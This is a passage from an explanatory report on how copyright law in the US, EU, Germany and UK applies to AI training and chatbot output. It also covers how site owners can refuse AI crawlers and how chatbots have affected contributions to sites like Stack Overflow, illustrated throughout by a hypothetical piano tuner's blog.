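An author who objects to training may have a fair moral complaint but no legal claim. Copyright gives the piano tuner control over copies of her wording, and publishing a post for free doesn't weaken that control. It doesn't cover the facts and methods in the post, so a rival or a chatbot may explain in different words that damp swells the felt. Verfassungsblog (2025) distinguishes three places where a developer might copy her wording: in training, in the finished model if its weights contain her text, and in the model's output.

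An author's legal position is strongest when a model's output repeats her text. Whether she can forbid training on it depends on the country. In the European Union she can usually forbid it in advance, but in the United States a developer may not need her permission.

### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no specific rule for AI training, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence for some copying without permission. Courts decide case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A transformative purpose, one that differs from the original's, counts heavily in the defendant's favour.

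In June 2025, two judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other. Both found it highly transformative, but they agreed on little else. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, and Alsup treated keeping them as a separate use that later training didn't excuse.

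In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as a step towards training, so the transformative purpose of training counted in favour of the downloads too. He left open a separate claim that Meta had passed parts of the books to others while downloading them.

The judges also disagreed about generated books that compete with human ones without copying them. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce competing works. Chhabria thought this missed the scale of the problem, because a person with a model can produce countless works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort. He expected that flooding a market would often make training unlawful. Meta still won, because the 13 authors who sued offered almost no evidence of such harm.

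The main question is what counts as harm to the market for a book. Copyright has never protected a novelist from rivals who learned from her and wrote something different, which supports Alsup. But a court deciding fair use must also consider how the copying affects the value of the original, and copying millions of books to build a machine that undersells them plainly affects it. An author who relies on Chhabria's argument still has to show that training on copyrighted work caused the harm. Sales of stock pictures made without AI have fallen, but that doesn't prove that training was the cause. A blogger who sells nothing would find the argument even harder to make.

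### The first appeal

The first American appeals court to decide a case about AI training sided with the copyright owner. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the Third Circuit's September opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross had built a search engine to compete with Westlaw, a legal research service. Its contractors wrote training questions by copying Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court decision. The court held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

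Ross's users never saw a headnote, because the system returned only passages from public court decisions. The court found that this made little difference, since Ross and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross also pointed out that it had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work. It added that "ease is not a justification for copying" and that Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court decisions.

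Parts of this reasoning would help the tuner. Her post is a complete work, even if it is a small part of the corpus, and a chatbot that explains a sticking key does much the same job as the post. But Ross's system didn't generate text, and Ross openly set out to replace the one company whose work it had copied. A chatbot has many uses, and its developer could argue that no free collection of text would have been enough to build it.

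*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the broader view of the ruling. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The doctrine matters for practical writing because an instruction such as "squeeze the bushing with pliers" can be worded in only a few ways. Ross has asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

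### Why the Anthropic settlement left out the free web

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them. The judge rejected objections that the payments were too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

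To qualify, a work had to meet all of these conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries.
- It had an ISBN, the standard number for books, or Amazon's equivalent.
- Its owner had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration also came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

Registration mattered because it makes statutory damages available, which a court can award without proof of loss. They normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to avoid a trial.

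The tuner's post meets none of the conditions. Blogs don't have ISBNs, few bloggers register their posts, and a crawler can fetch an open page without using a pirate site. Writers who publish freely therefore lose the argument that has earned authors the most money so far. The settlement also set no precedent for other developers, and it compensated authors for the pirated copies rather than for training, which Alsup had already allowed.

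### Reserving rights in the European Union

The EU wrote an exception for text and data mining into its 2019 copyright directive. Mining means using software to analyse text or data for patterns and other information. Anyone may copy works for this purpose, even for profit, if they have lawful access and the rights holder hasn't reserved the right. They may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires, as Euroconsumers (2026) explains. A page that anyone can read satisfies the access condition, so an author who publishes freely has to rely on reserving her rights. (Universities and similar bodies have a separate exception for scientific research, and authors can't opt out of that one.)

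Legislators wrote the exception before ChatGPT existed, so lawyers disagreed about whether training a generative model counts as mining. The Court of Justice, the EU's top court, is now considering its first case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the court in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November. An advocate general proposes an answer before the judges decide, but they don't have to follow it.

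Szpunar thinks that training involves copying but that the exception generally permits it. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training isn't copying, because a model encodes statistical patterns instead of an author's expression. He adds that the exception would cover it anyway unless the author had opted out. Under either view, the practical advice to an author who objects to training is to opt out. Szpunar's view of training may carry less weight than the rest of his opinion. He considers the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles.

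An author who publishes online must reserve her rights in a form that machines can read. Courts have disagreed about what that means. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts a Hamburg approach that treats a reservation as a declaration to people with an Amsterdam approach that treats it as an instruction to machines. In the Amsterdam case, news publishers had blocked several named AI crawlers, but the court found that this didn't reserve their rights against a company whose crawler wasn't on the list. In December 2025, a higher court in Hamburg also rejected a photo agency's notice in ordinary English, because nobody had shown that software could interpret it in 2021, when the copying took place.

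According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out, including Google-Extended, a setting in that file that tells Google not to use a site to train its Gemini models. He would also accept a sentence in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. If the judges agree, robots.txt will have legal force in the EU that it lacks in the United States, where a New York judge ruled in December 2025 that ignoring the file doesn't amount to breaking a digital lock.

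A reservation doesn't undo copying that was lawful when it happened, and it may not help against a developer that trains its models outside the EU. The tuner's robots.txt also doesn't cover copies of the post on other people's sites.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had two further duties since August 2025. They must adopt a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, and publish a summary of what they trained on. For models put on the market before then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply, but the Act doesn't entitle authors to payment.

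Szpunar says authors can use these summaries to check whether a developer respected their refusal. The summaries won't help the tuner much. Under the Commission's template, large developers need to name only the top 10 per cent of the web domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took, and a small blog will rarely be among them.

### When a model repeats a text

A German court has ruled that the exception covers only copying for analysis. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics, because anyone could extract them, and that storing them went beyond mining. It found that ChatGPT's answers also infringed copyright, and held OpenAI responsible rather than the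 users who typed the prompts.

The ruling came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal. It also concerned famous lyrics, which appear on a great many websites. Models memorise very little of most texts, so few bloggers could show that the weights contain their work. But an author who can show it has a claim under the ruling, whether or not she opted out.

Chatbots can also repeat a page they have just retrieved, and Szpunar thinks the court should decide this part of Like Company's case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his test. An answer may infringe if the chatbot got round a paywall or another effective barrier to reach the article, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's form of expression that the user no longer needs the original. Merely reporting the facts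 is allowed. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business or if it hasn't taken credible steps to prevent it.

The example in the case shows how much an author may have to prove. The publisher, Like Company, had run an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Gemini, asked for a summary, invented a pool measuring 25 metres by 15 and critics who worried about the animals. Szpunar doubts that this summary infringes. An inaccurate summary in new words copies less of the article than an accurate one would.

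He also rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly license their articles for chatbots by making them free to read. Authors who publish freely should welcome this, but the case concerns a special right for press publishers, which ordinary bloggers don't have. The tuner would have to rely on copyright, and the court might not apply the same test to a copyright claim.

### The United Kingdom

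British law allows copying for text and data analysis only if the research is non-commercial. A company needs permission to train a commercial model in Britain, but it can avoid the rule by training abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then ruled in November 2025 that an image model wasn't itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling a week later, although the judges applied different laws to different kinds of evidence. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, but this stopped being its preferred option after many writers and musicians objected.

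### When does a Creative Commons licence bind a developer?

Open licences have legal force. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free model-railway software whose licence required credit. An American appeals court held that someone who ignored that condition could be infringing copyright, even though the author charged nothing.

But a licence's conditions bind a developer only if it needed permission to use the work, so Creative Commons' guidance on AI training starts with whether permission is needed. If fair use or the mining exception covers the training, the developer can ignore the licence.

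If the developer does need permission, CC BY gives it. The license requires credit when someone shares the work or an adaptation with the public, so a developer that copies the tuner's post onto its own servers and trains on it there doesn't yet have to credit her. It may have to if it publishes the corpus, or if the model contains her text or repeats it. So where training needs permission, an author who chose CC BY can be worse off than one who reserved all rights, because she has already given that permission.

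This also complicates opting out in the EU. Creative Commons said in 2021 that nobody should read its licences as reserving rights against mining, so the tuner would need robots.txt as well. But if her posts are under CC BY, adding robots.txt removes only the mining exception. A developer can still rely on the licence, which she can't revoke for copies that people already have. A licence that forbids commercial use would serve her better with robots.txt, since a company would then have neither the exception nor a licence to rely on.

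### One repeated paragraph in two legal systems

Suppose the tuner published her post under CC BY and finds a chatbot repeating a 120-word paragraph from it without naming her. She should first save the prompt, the answer and the date, then check whether the chatbot retrieved her page, which is more likely than memorisation for an obscure post. Either way, the chatbot has copied her wording. Her claim is weak if the paragraph is a plain list of steps, because others would write it in much the same way, but much stronger if it includes her dry jokes about the weather.

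In the United States, the company would probably plead fair use. The rulings in favour of training wouldn't decide the case, since the plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't complain about anything Claude had written. The company could argue that it used only 15 per cent of an 800-word post and did no measurable harm. If the court agreed, the tuner would have no right to credit. If the court disagreed, the company would need the licence, which it would have lost by failing to name her. Under the current version of CC BY, the company gets the licence back if it corrects the omission within 30 days of discovering it, though she can still claim for the earlier breach.

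An American author must register her work before she can sue for infringement. If the tuner registered only after the copying began, she can't get statutory damages or recover her lawyer's fees. She can still claim her actual losses and the company's profits from the copying, but both are probably close to nothing. If she had registered in time, she could in most cases claim at least $750 for each work, but a thousand answers repeating the same post would count as one work. A federal lawsuit can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

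Filing a claim with the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, costs $100 and doesn't require a lawyer. The board can award up to $7,500 for a work that the author registered late. But the company can refuse to take part, which ends the case before the board.

She might also claim that the company deliberately removed her name from the text, which is a separate offence under American law with damages of at least $2,500. This claim doesn't require registration, but she would have to prove what the company knew. Courts have also ruled inconsistently on such claims. In 2024 one New York judge dismissed Raw Story's claim against OpenAI because the news site had shown no concrete harm, while another let The Intercept's go ahead.

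If she lives in Germany, she doesn't need to register anything. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that even eleven words can be protected if they reflect the author's own creative choices. Under the Munich ruling, the mining exception wouldn't excuse the repetition, so the company would need her licence and would have broken its terms. She could demand that the company stop repeating the paragraph or start crediting her. Her claim about the training would be much weaker, because she didn't reserve her rights and her licence allows copying.

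German courts often set damages at what a licence would have cost, and the author's licence was free. In 2014 a Cologne appeals court applied this reasoning to a photograph under a Creative Commons licence and valued the missing credit at nothing. The losing side normally pays both sides' legal costs, so if the court valued her claim at €10,000, losing at first instance would cost her roughly €5,000.

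Writing to the company is cheaper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed a voluntary EU code that commits them to provide a contact for copyright complaints and take steps against infringing output. The tuner might get her name added or the paragraph blocked. But if the company only blocks the paragraph, the chatbot can still explain her repair in other words without mentioning her.

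## Can a site refuse models and still reach people?

The piano tuner has little legal say over what models do with her post, so she may try to block them by technical means. She can refuse training and lose almost no search traffic. Refusing AI search is a harder choice, because she loses its links and people may still settle for an answer built from other tuners' pages.

### Six ways to refuse

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
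|---|---|---|---|
| A robots.txt rule against a training crawler, such as GPTBot | Future visits by that crawler | Past visits, copies on other sites, crawlers that ignore the file | Nothing in ordinary search |
| A robots.txt rule against Google-Extended | Training of Google's Gemini models on the site | AI Overviews | Nothing in ordinary search |
| A robots.txt rule against an AI search crawler, such as OAI-SearchBot | Future visits by that crawler | Visits that a user's own request sets off | Links from that service |
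| Blocking by a network provider | Requests from any crawler on the provider's list | Crawlers in disguise | Nothing in ordinary search, if the list spares search engines |
| A login | Nearly all crawlers | Members who copy the text elsewhere | Casual readers and most search traffic |
| Google's setting for AI features | Use of the site in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training, and answers built from other sites | Links from those features |

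Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search index, fetches the post with or without the Google-Extended rule, which covers only what Google may do with the text afterwards. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* confirms that the rule doesn't affect a site's place in Search or keep it out of AI Overviews. The tuner also can't easily check whether Google follows the rule. If she blocks GPTBot, she can look in her server's log to see whether it still visits, but Googlebot's visits look the same whether or not Google trains on her page.

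A login is the most effective barrier, but it also stops the man in Lisbon, which is why White warns authors against such walls.

### Do crawlers obey?

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites one study in which the major AI crawlers generally obeyed robots.txt and another that found only moderate compliance, partly because of spoofing. A crawler identifies itself with a line of text called a user agent, and its operator can write anything there. If a log shows GPTBot fetching a forbidden page, the visitor may therefore have been somebody else's program using that name. A crawler that presents itself as an ordinary browser may not show up as a violation.

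Counts of crawlers that break sites' rules can be too high or too low. Counts from companies that sell blocking, such as Cloudflare, need extra care because these companies gain customers when crawlers appear to break the rules.

Network providers like Cloudflare receive a site's traffic before the site does, so they can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues looked for active blocking by requesting pages under the names of AI crawlers. About 17 per cent of reputable news sites refused requests under both of the Anthropic crawler names they tried. All the blocking they detected relied on the user agent, the name a crawler gives when it requests a page, so it would not have stopped a crawler that gave a false name.

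### Does blocking cost readers?

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large news sites up to May 2024. About three-quarters of them blocked AI crawlers, mostly from mid-2023. Within six weeks of starting to block, these sites had lost about 7 per cent of their weekly visits relative to sites that, over the same weeks, had not yet blocked crawlers or never did.

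Some of the missing visits could have been bots, so Zhao and Berman repeated the comparison with records of American households' browsing. They again estimated a loss of 6 or 7 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of about 14 per cent to a gain of 2. A different statistical method put the loss in the household records at only about 2 per cent. (An earlier draft had a much larger figure for total visits, and the headline of PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired* still gives it as 23 per cent.)

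Most of the blocking sites changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time, and their visits had not been falling faster than other sites' before they blocked. But 24 of the 30 sites eventually blocked, which left only six that never did for comparison. The effect also stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and Zhao and Berman found no loss among news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic.

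They suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. If so, it happened surprisingly fast, because blocking a training crawler doesn't change existing models, and AI services sent news sites few readers before May 2024. The tuner's site is tiny and has no famous name, so the tuner has little reason to expect a 7 per cent loss from blocking GPTBot.

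Blocking a search crawler is more likely to reduce a site's traffic than blocking a training crawler. According to Liu, *Opting Out of Generative AI?*, a 2026 paper by Yu-Kai Lin, found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. This fits the explanation that sites lose traffic because they lose links. An author who objects to training but wants readers can therefore block the training crawler, GPTBot, and allow the search crawler, OAI-SearchBot.

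### How Google tied two things together

Until 2026, Google offered no such choice about AI Overviews, which it builds from the same index as its ordinary results. A site could keep out of them by blocking Googlebot and leaving Google Search. It could also forbid Google to quote any text from its pages, but then its ordinary search listing lost its description too. In an experiment Google ran in 2019, a similar change cut traffic to news publishers by 45 per cent. Very few sites forbade quotation. Liu found that only 0.2 per cent of listings had no description.

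Economists call such an arrangement a tie. A company supplies something its partners can't do without, here a place in Google Search, only if they also accept a second deal. The tie could harm authors by making them hand over text they would otherwise withhold or charge for. It could also harm rivals such as OpenAI, which can't offer sites as many visitors and so may have to pay for text that Google gets free.

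Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, and Chegg, which sells homework help, sued Google over this in 2025. An American court dismissed both suits in 2026, and the companies have appealed. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025.

Britain acted first, on 3 June 2026, when its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its generative AI without a penalty in ordinary search. Google must also credit sources clearly and show publishers how people use their content in AI answers. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) uses "publisher" for anyone who puts content on the web, so the order applies beyond newspapers.

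The CMA's order has some large gaps. It covers only the answers that Google shows to people in Britain. Google doesn't have to remove text its models have already learned from, and it may still use withheld pages that it finds in open datasets. Several publishers complained that this exception would let Google get round their refusals. The CMA replied that anyone can use such datasets and that its order concerns what Google collects for Search.

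Google responded by adding a setting to Search Console, the tool owners use to manage how their sites appear in Google. Some British owners could use it from 17 June, and owners everywhere from 31 August. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, the setting generally takes effect within a day or two and doesn't influence ranking elsewhere in Search. It doesn't affect training, so owners who want to keep their material out of both AI answers and training also need Google-Extended. Google also warns that material from other sites will remain in AI answers and "may appear similar to yours".

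### Almost nobody left

Publishers had demanded a way to opt out of Google's AI Overviews for more than a year, but Liu found that almost none of them used the new setting in its first eleven weeks. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in Google's ordinary results but no longer appeared as sources in AI Overviews. Liu could check this method against Zyppy, a search consultancy that announced it had used the setting for most of September. Before Zyppy opted out, AI Overviews cited it on 6 of the 10 results pages where it ranked in the top ten. While it was opted out, they cited it on none of 7.

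Liu focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, since they seemed the most likely to leave, and compared them with 180,000 that blocked none. The main data were archived American results pages for 129,000 searches. Each search had two pages from before 31 August and one from after.

A second set of records covered the first week. Of the 14,871 blocking sites that overviews cited often enough to track, more than 99.5 per cent were still cited at the end of that week. By mid-November, the share of sites that ranked in the top ten but got no citations had not risen among large or small sites.

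Liu then followed the same sites on the same searches, which makes smaller changes easier to detect. After 31 August, the rate at which overviews cited the sites that blocked Google-Extended rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to non-blockers, from about 43 per cent. If many blockers had left, their rate would have fallen.

That estimate limits how much any one site counts. Without the limit, it becomes a fall of 2.6 points, but that comes from three very large sites: Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit. Overviews still cited all three, and citations of similar sites that didn't block Google-Extended, such as eBay and Quora, fell just as far in September. Google had probably changed how it chose its sources.

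Of the 423 blocking sites that Liu could follow individually, only Reuters disappeared from overviews. It ranked on 108 results pages in November, but overviews never cited it. Reuters hasn't said whether it used the setting. Chegg and Penske Media's sites still appeared in overviews, though both companies had gone to court over the tie.

Eleven weeks is a short time, and sites were slow to use earlier controls. Of a group of sites that block Google-Extended today, only about a quarter had done so within three months of its launch. One departure in 423 is 0.24 per cent, and the upper end of the confidence interval is 1.3 per cent. Even if the true share were 1.3 per cent and three times as many sites left later, the total would be only about 5 per cent.

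Blocking crawlers also doesn't reliably show that a site wants to leave AI Overviews. Nearly two-thirds of the sites that refused Google-Extended used a ready-made list from Cloudflare, and some of their owners may never have thought about Google specifically. But Liu found no decline among publishers that had written the rule by hand. The method would miss a site that withdrew only a few sections.

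### Why a site stays when all might gain by leaving

Liu's result shows that most sites did not stay in AI Overviews because of the threat of losing search traffic, but that doesn't mean they like being there. Some may be waiting to see what happens to others. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* points out that sites are included by default and lack the figures to judge the risk of leaving.

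A site may also be right to stay in overviews even if they harm it. Suppose ten piano sites share the clicks from 1,000 searches on which Google shows an overview. At the rates Agarwal and Sen measured, people would click about 380 times with the overview and 610 times without it. About 30 of the 380 clicks (8 per cent) would come through links in the overview, and the other 350 through ordinary results. The table shows how many clicks one site gets, depending on whether it and the other nine stay or leave.

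| | This site stays | This site leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine stay | 38 | 35 |
| The other nine leave | 65 | 61 |

If all ten stay, each gets 38 of the 380 clicks. A site that leaves alone loses its 3 clicks from the overview and gains nothing, because Google still has nine other sources. If all ten leave, Google has nothing to build an overview from, and each site gets 61 clicks. But if only nine leave, the last one can get 65 by keeping its 35 ordinary clicks and collecting all 30 from the overview. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each site does better by staying whatever the others do, yet all ten would be better off if they left together.

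The example assumes that people click an overview's links as often when it has one source as when it has ten. It also assumes that there are no piano sites beyond those ten. Most subjects have other sites, so the overview might remain even if a large group of sites left. As with training, publishers whose work is hard to replace have a better chance.

A site that leaves AI Overviews while others stay loses little, however. If the example is roughly right, a tuner who hates the idea of appearing in them would give up 3 clicks in 38. She might lose more if her absence eventually hurt her ranking, which Agarwal and Sen consider possible and Google denies.

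The CMA hopes the right to leave will help publishers bargain with Google even if they never use it. Publishers couldn't credibly threaten to leave before, because leaving also meant losing search traffic. The CMA has also told Parliament that it may take further measures, including on payment, if publishers still don't get a fair exchange. Hello Partner's *Are Publishers Actually Opting Out of Google's AI Search?* reports that the European Commission wants to know whether publishers will use the setting. Liu's answer so far is no, but the Commission can't tell from low use alone whether sites are content or unable to act together.

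By March 2027, Google must let site owners keep individual pages out of its AI answers, at least those shown in Britain. The tuner could then keep her repair post out of AI Overviews while leaving her booking page in.

### Which sites refuse?

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with sites it associates with misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60 per cent of the reliable sites blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9 per cent of the others. The figure for reliable sites was 23 per cent in September 2023. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, found a similar gap among 9,611 news and media publishers, where 47 per cent of outlets rated high for accuracy restricted a crawler, compared with 8 per cent of those rated low.

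Reliable sites may refuse more often because they have more to protect, or because they tend to be larger and have staff to manage crawlers. Refusal is rare among small businesses that want customers to find them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that only 18 of 569 startups' sites blocked a training crawler.

These choices change the mix of pages open to developers. In Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample, misinformation sites made up 13 per cent of sites with a robots.txt file, but 26 per cent of those that blocked no AI crawlers (448 of 1,719). The proportions differ on the real web, and a site that blocks one crawler may allow others. Still, a developer that obeys robots.txt will find a worse selection of news sites than one that doesn't, unless it pays for access or finds copies elsewhere.

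The problem is milder for AI search. Zhu found that highly rated outlets were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse a company's training crawler than its search crawler. That gap narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare introduced a tool that blocks many AI crawlers with one click. Owners who use such tools without checking which crawlers they block may lose links they wanted to keep.

### What happens to archives and researchers?

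Blocking can also shut out people who have nothing to do with selling chatbots, such as researchers who study the web using Common Crawl's archive, which also supplies text for training. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the news media standards body IPTC, found that 41 per cent of the sites it tracked blocked Common Crawl's crawler, more than blocked OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, had opted out of Common Crawl by April 2026. Their trade association urged Common Crawl to honour requests to remove pages it already held. Three of the news sites that Zhao and Berman studied added rules for archival crawlers around the time they began to block AI crawlers.

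If an archive loses a newspaper's pages, historians lose part of the record, and nobody can check what an article said before the newspaper changed it. Research on blocking would also suffer. Liu relied on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive to find which sites refused AI crawlers, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the Internet Archive to show that refusals had increased.

Publishers reasonably reply that an archive anyone can download makes their other refusals much less effective. The CMA's exception for open datasets strengthens this reply, since a publisher that withholds its pages from Google but leaves them in such a dataset may not have kept them from Google at all. An archive could keep the pages and restrict bulk downloads, but this would inconvenience researchers as well as developers. For an ordinary blogger, whose pages few people would copy, an archive may be the only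 way her work outlasts her subscription to a blogging service.

### The dispute over new standards

Robots.txt sets rules for crawlers by name, but authors mostly care about how their writing is used. The tuner may want her page in search results but not in a training corpus, and to request this she has to know what each crawler collects pages for. A newer convention called Content Signals adds a line to robots.txt that states which uses the owner allows, such as search or training. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* found it on 26 of the 569 startups' sites.

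Many publishers asked the CMA for separate controls over training and grounding, which means using retrieved pages to support an answer. Google objected that publishers could then free ride by accepting the traffic that grounding brings while refusing the training that makes the products possible.

This is a weak objection, because Google already lets a site refuse Google-Extended and still appear in AI Overviews in Search. Sites also provide value whenever an answer relies on their pages, whether or not a model has trained on those pages. The CMA still decided not to require further separation, partly because too many controls could confuse the people who use them.

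Publishers also wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI does for search and training. They could then see what each crawler collected and block either one themselves. Cloudflare supported the idea, which would also make its blocking service more useful. Google said it would be very expensive, and the CMA rejected it because even a small extra load on each site would add up across the web. The CMA also doubted that separate crawlers would settle the question of trust, since someone would still have to check that Google didn't pass pages from one system to the other.

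Google warned that controls for single pages could do harm if the industry later settled on a different standard, and the CMA has agreed to reconsider its requirement if that happens. With a shared standard, the tuner would not have to learn separate rules for each AI company. But it would not make crawler operators follow her instructions unless a law or a contract gave them a reason to.

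## Do people publish less, and would payment or credit change that?

Blocking crawlers affects only what the piano tuner has already written. Readers and the developers of future models need her to keep writing, and she may stop if she gets nothing in return. Contributions to some public sites have fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared, while contributions to others have held up. Whether money or credit would help depends on what the people who stopped used to get from publishing.

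### The paradox of reuse

In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Dario Taraborelli described a "paradox of reuse". As Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Good Question!*, the more useful a site's content becomes to outside services, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that produced it. Wikipedia finds its editors among its readers. Some spot a mistake, notice the edit button and correct it, and a few of them stay for years, but people who read the same text in a chatbot's answer don't see an edit button.

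The damage would appear slowly. Suppose a volunteer wiki about pianos has 200 editors. Each month 5 per cent of them leave, which is 10 people, and 10 readers take their place. Chatbots then draw away a fifth of the readers, so only 8 join each month. The number of editors drifts down towards 160, where departures and arrivals balance again, but after a year it is still about 182:

160 + 40 × 0.95¹² ≈ 182

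A study that stopped there would find a fall of 9 per cent and miss more than half of the eventual loss.

This arithmetic assumes that the readers who stay away were as likely as the others to become editors. They may not have been, since someone who only wanted a composer's date of birth was never likely to join. In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research as finding mixed effects on Wikipedia's readership and muted effects on editing. Researchers had already documented a decline in participation by 2013, so a further decline wouldn't by itself prove that chatbots were to blame. White's fear that AI companies will deprive Wikipedia of future editors is therefore reasonable but unconfirmed.

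### Where contributions fell

The fall is much clearer at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users could not easily access ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to those sites, according to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025).

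The number of new questions on Stack Overflow kept falling, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024, a drop of 76 per cent, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT can't account for all of this. Activity was already declining before 2022, moderators went on strike in 2023, and users protested in 2024 when the company behind the site partnered with OpenAI. The original comparison with Chinese programmers is also less useful for later years, because they now have capable chatbots of their own.

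Burtch and colleagues found that Stack Overflow lost about 12 per cent of its daily visits after ChatGPT's release, while Reddit's programming communities had no comparable drop. The usual explanation is that Reddit users have stronger social ties and come partly for company. Later evidence only partly supports this explanation, because Reddit's experience-sharing communities lost most of their advantage after Google launched AI Mode. Social ties may protect a forum better against a service that gives a single answer than against one that can hold a conversation.

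People can also stop contributing because they object to how a company uses their work. Peukert and colleagues studied Unsplash, a free photo site that released some of its pictures as a dataset for AI in 2020. According to Wachs and colleagues, photographers whose pictures were in the dataset then uploaded less and left the site at higher rates. Image generators couldn't yet compete with these photographers, so they probably didn't cut back or leave because they were losing customers. The two causes are harder to separate in more recent evidence, because the stock artists Goldberg studied were also losing sales. Established book authors have so far kept up their output, so writers may react less strongly than photographers did.

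### Fewer questions or less knowledge?

A forum can lose most of its questions without losing most of its new knowledge. Suppose a piano forum receives 100 questions a month, of which 80 repeat ones that members have already answered and 20 are new. If people start asking chatbots 70 of the repeats and 5 of the new ones instead, the forum's total falls by 75 per cent, about as much as Stack Overflow's did, but the number of new questions falls only from 20 to 15.

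Something like this has probably happened. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) cites research showing that the questions people still ask on Stack Overflow have become more complex and difficult. Most of the 217 people in Pang and colleagues' survey used AI for convenience, but they still went to forums with complex or ambiguous questions and when trust mattered. The researchers recruited partly on Reddit and the Chinese forum Zhihu, so the sample favours people who like forums. But the loss of repeat questions can't explain the whole decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and that the remaining posts received much the same votes as before. If only trivial questions had disappeared, beginners should have cut back more and the average vote should have risen.

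The five new questions that went to a chatbot are a real loss to the public. A tuner may have spent an hour with the chatbot working out why a rare piano buzzes. The solution is now in a private conversation, which the company might train on but other tuners can't look up.

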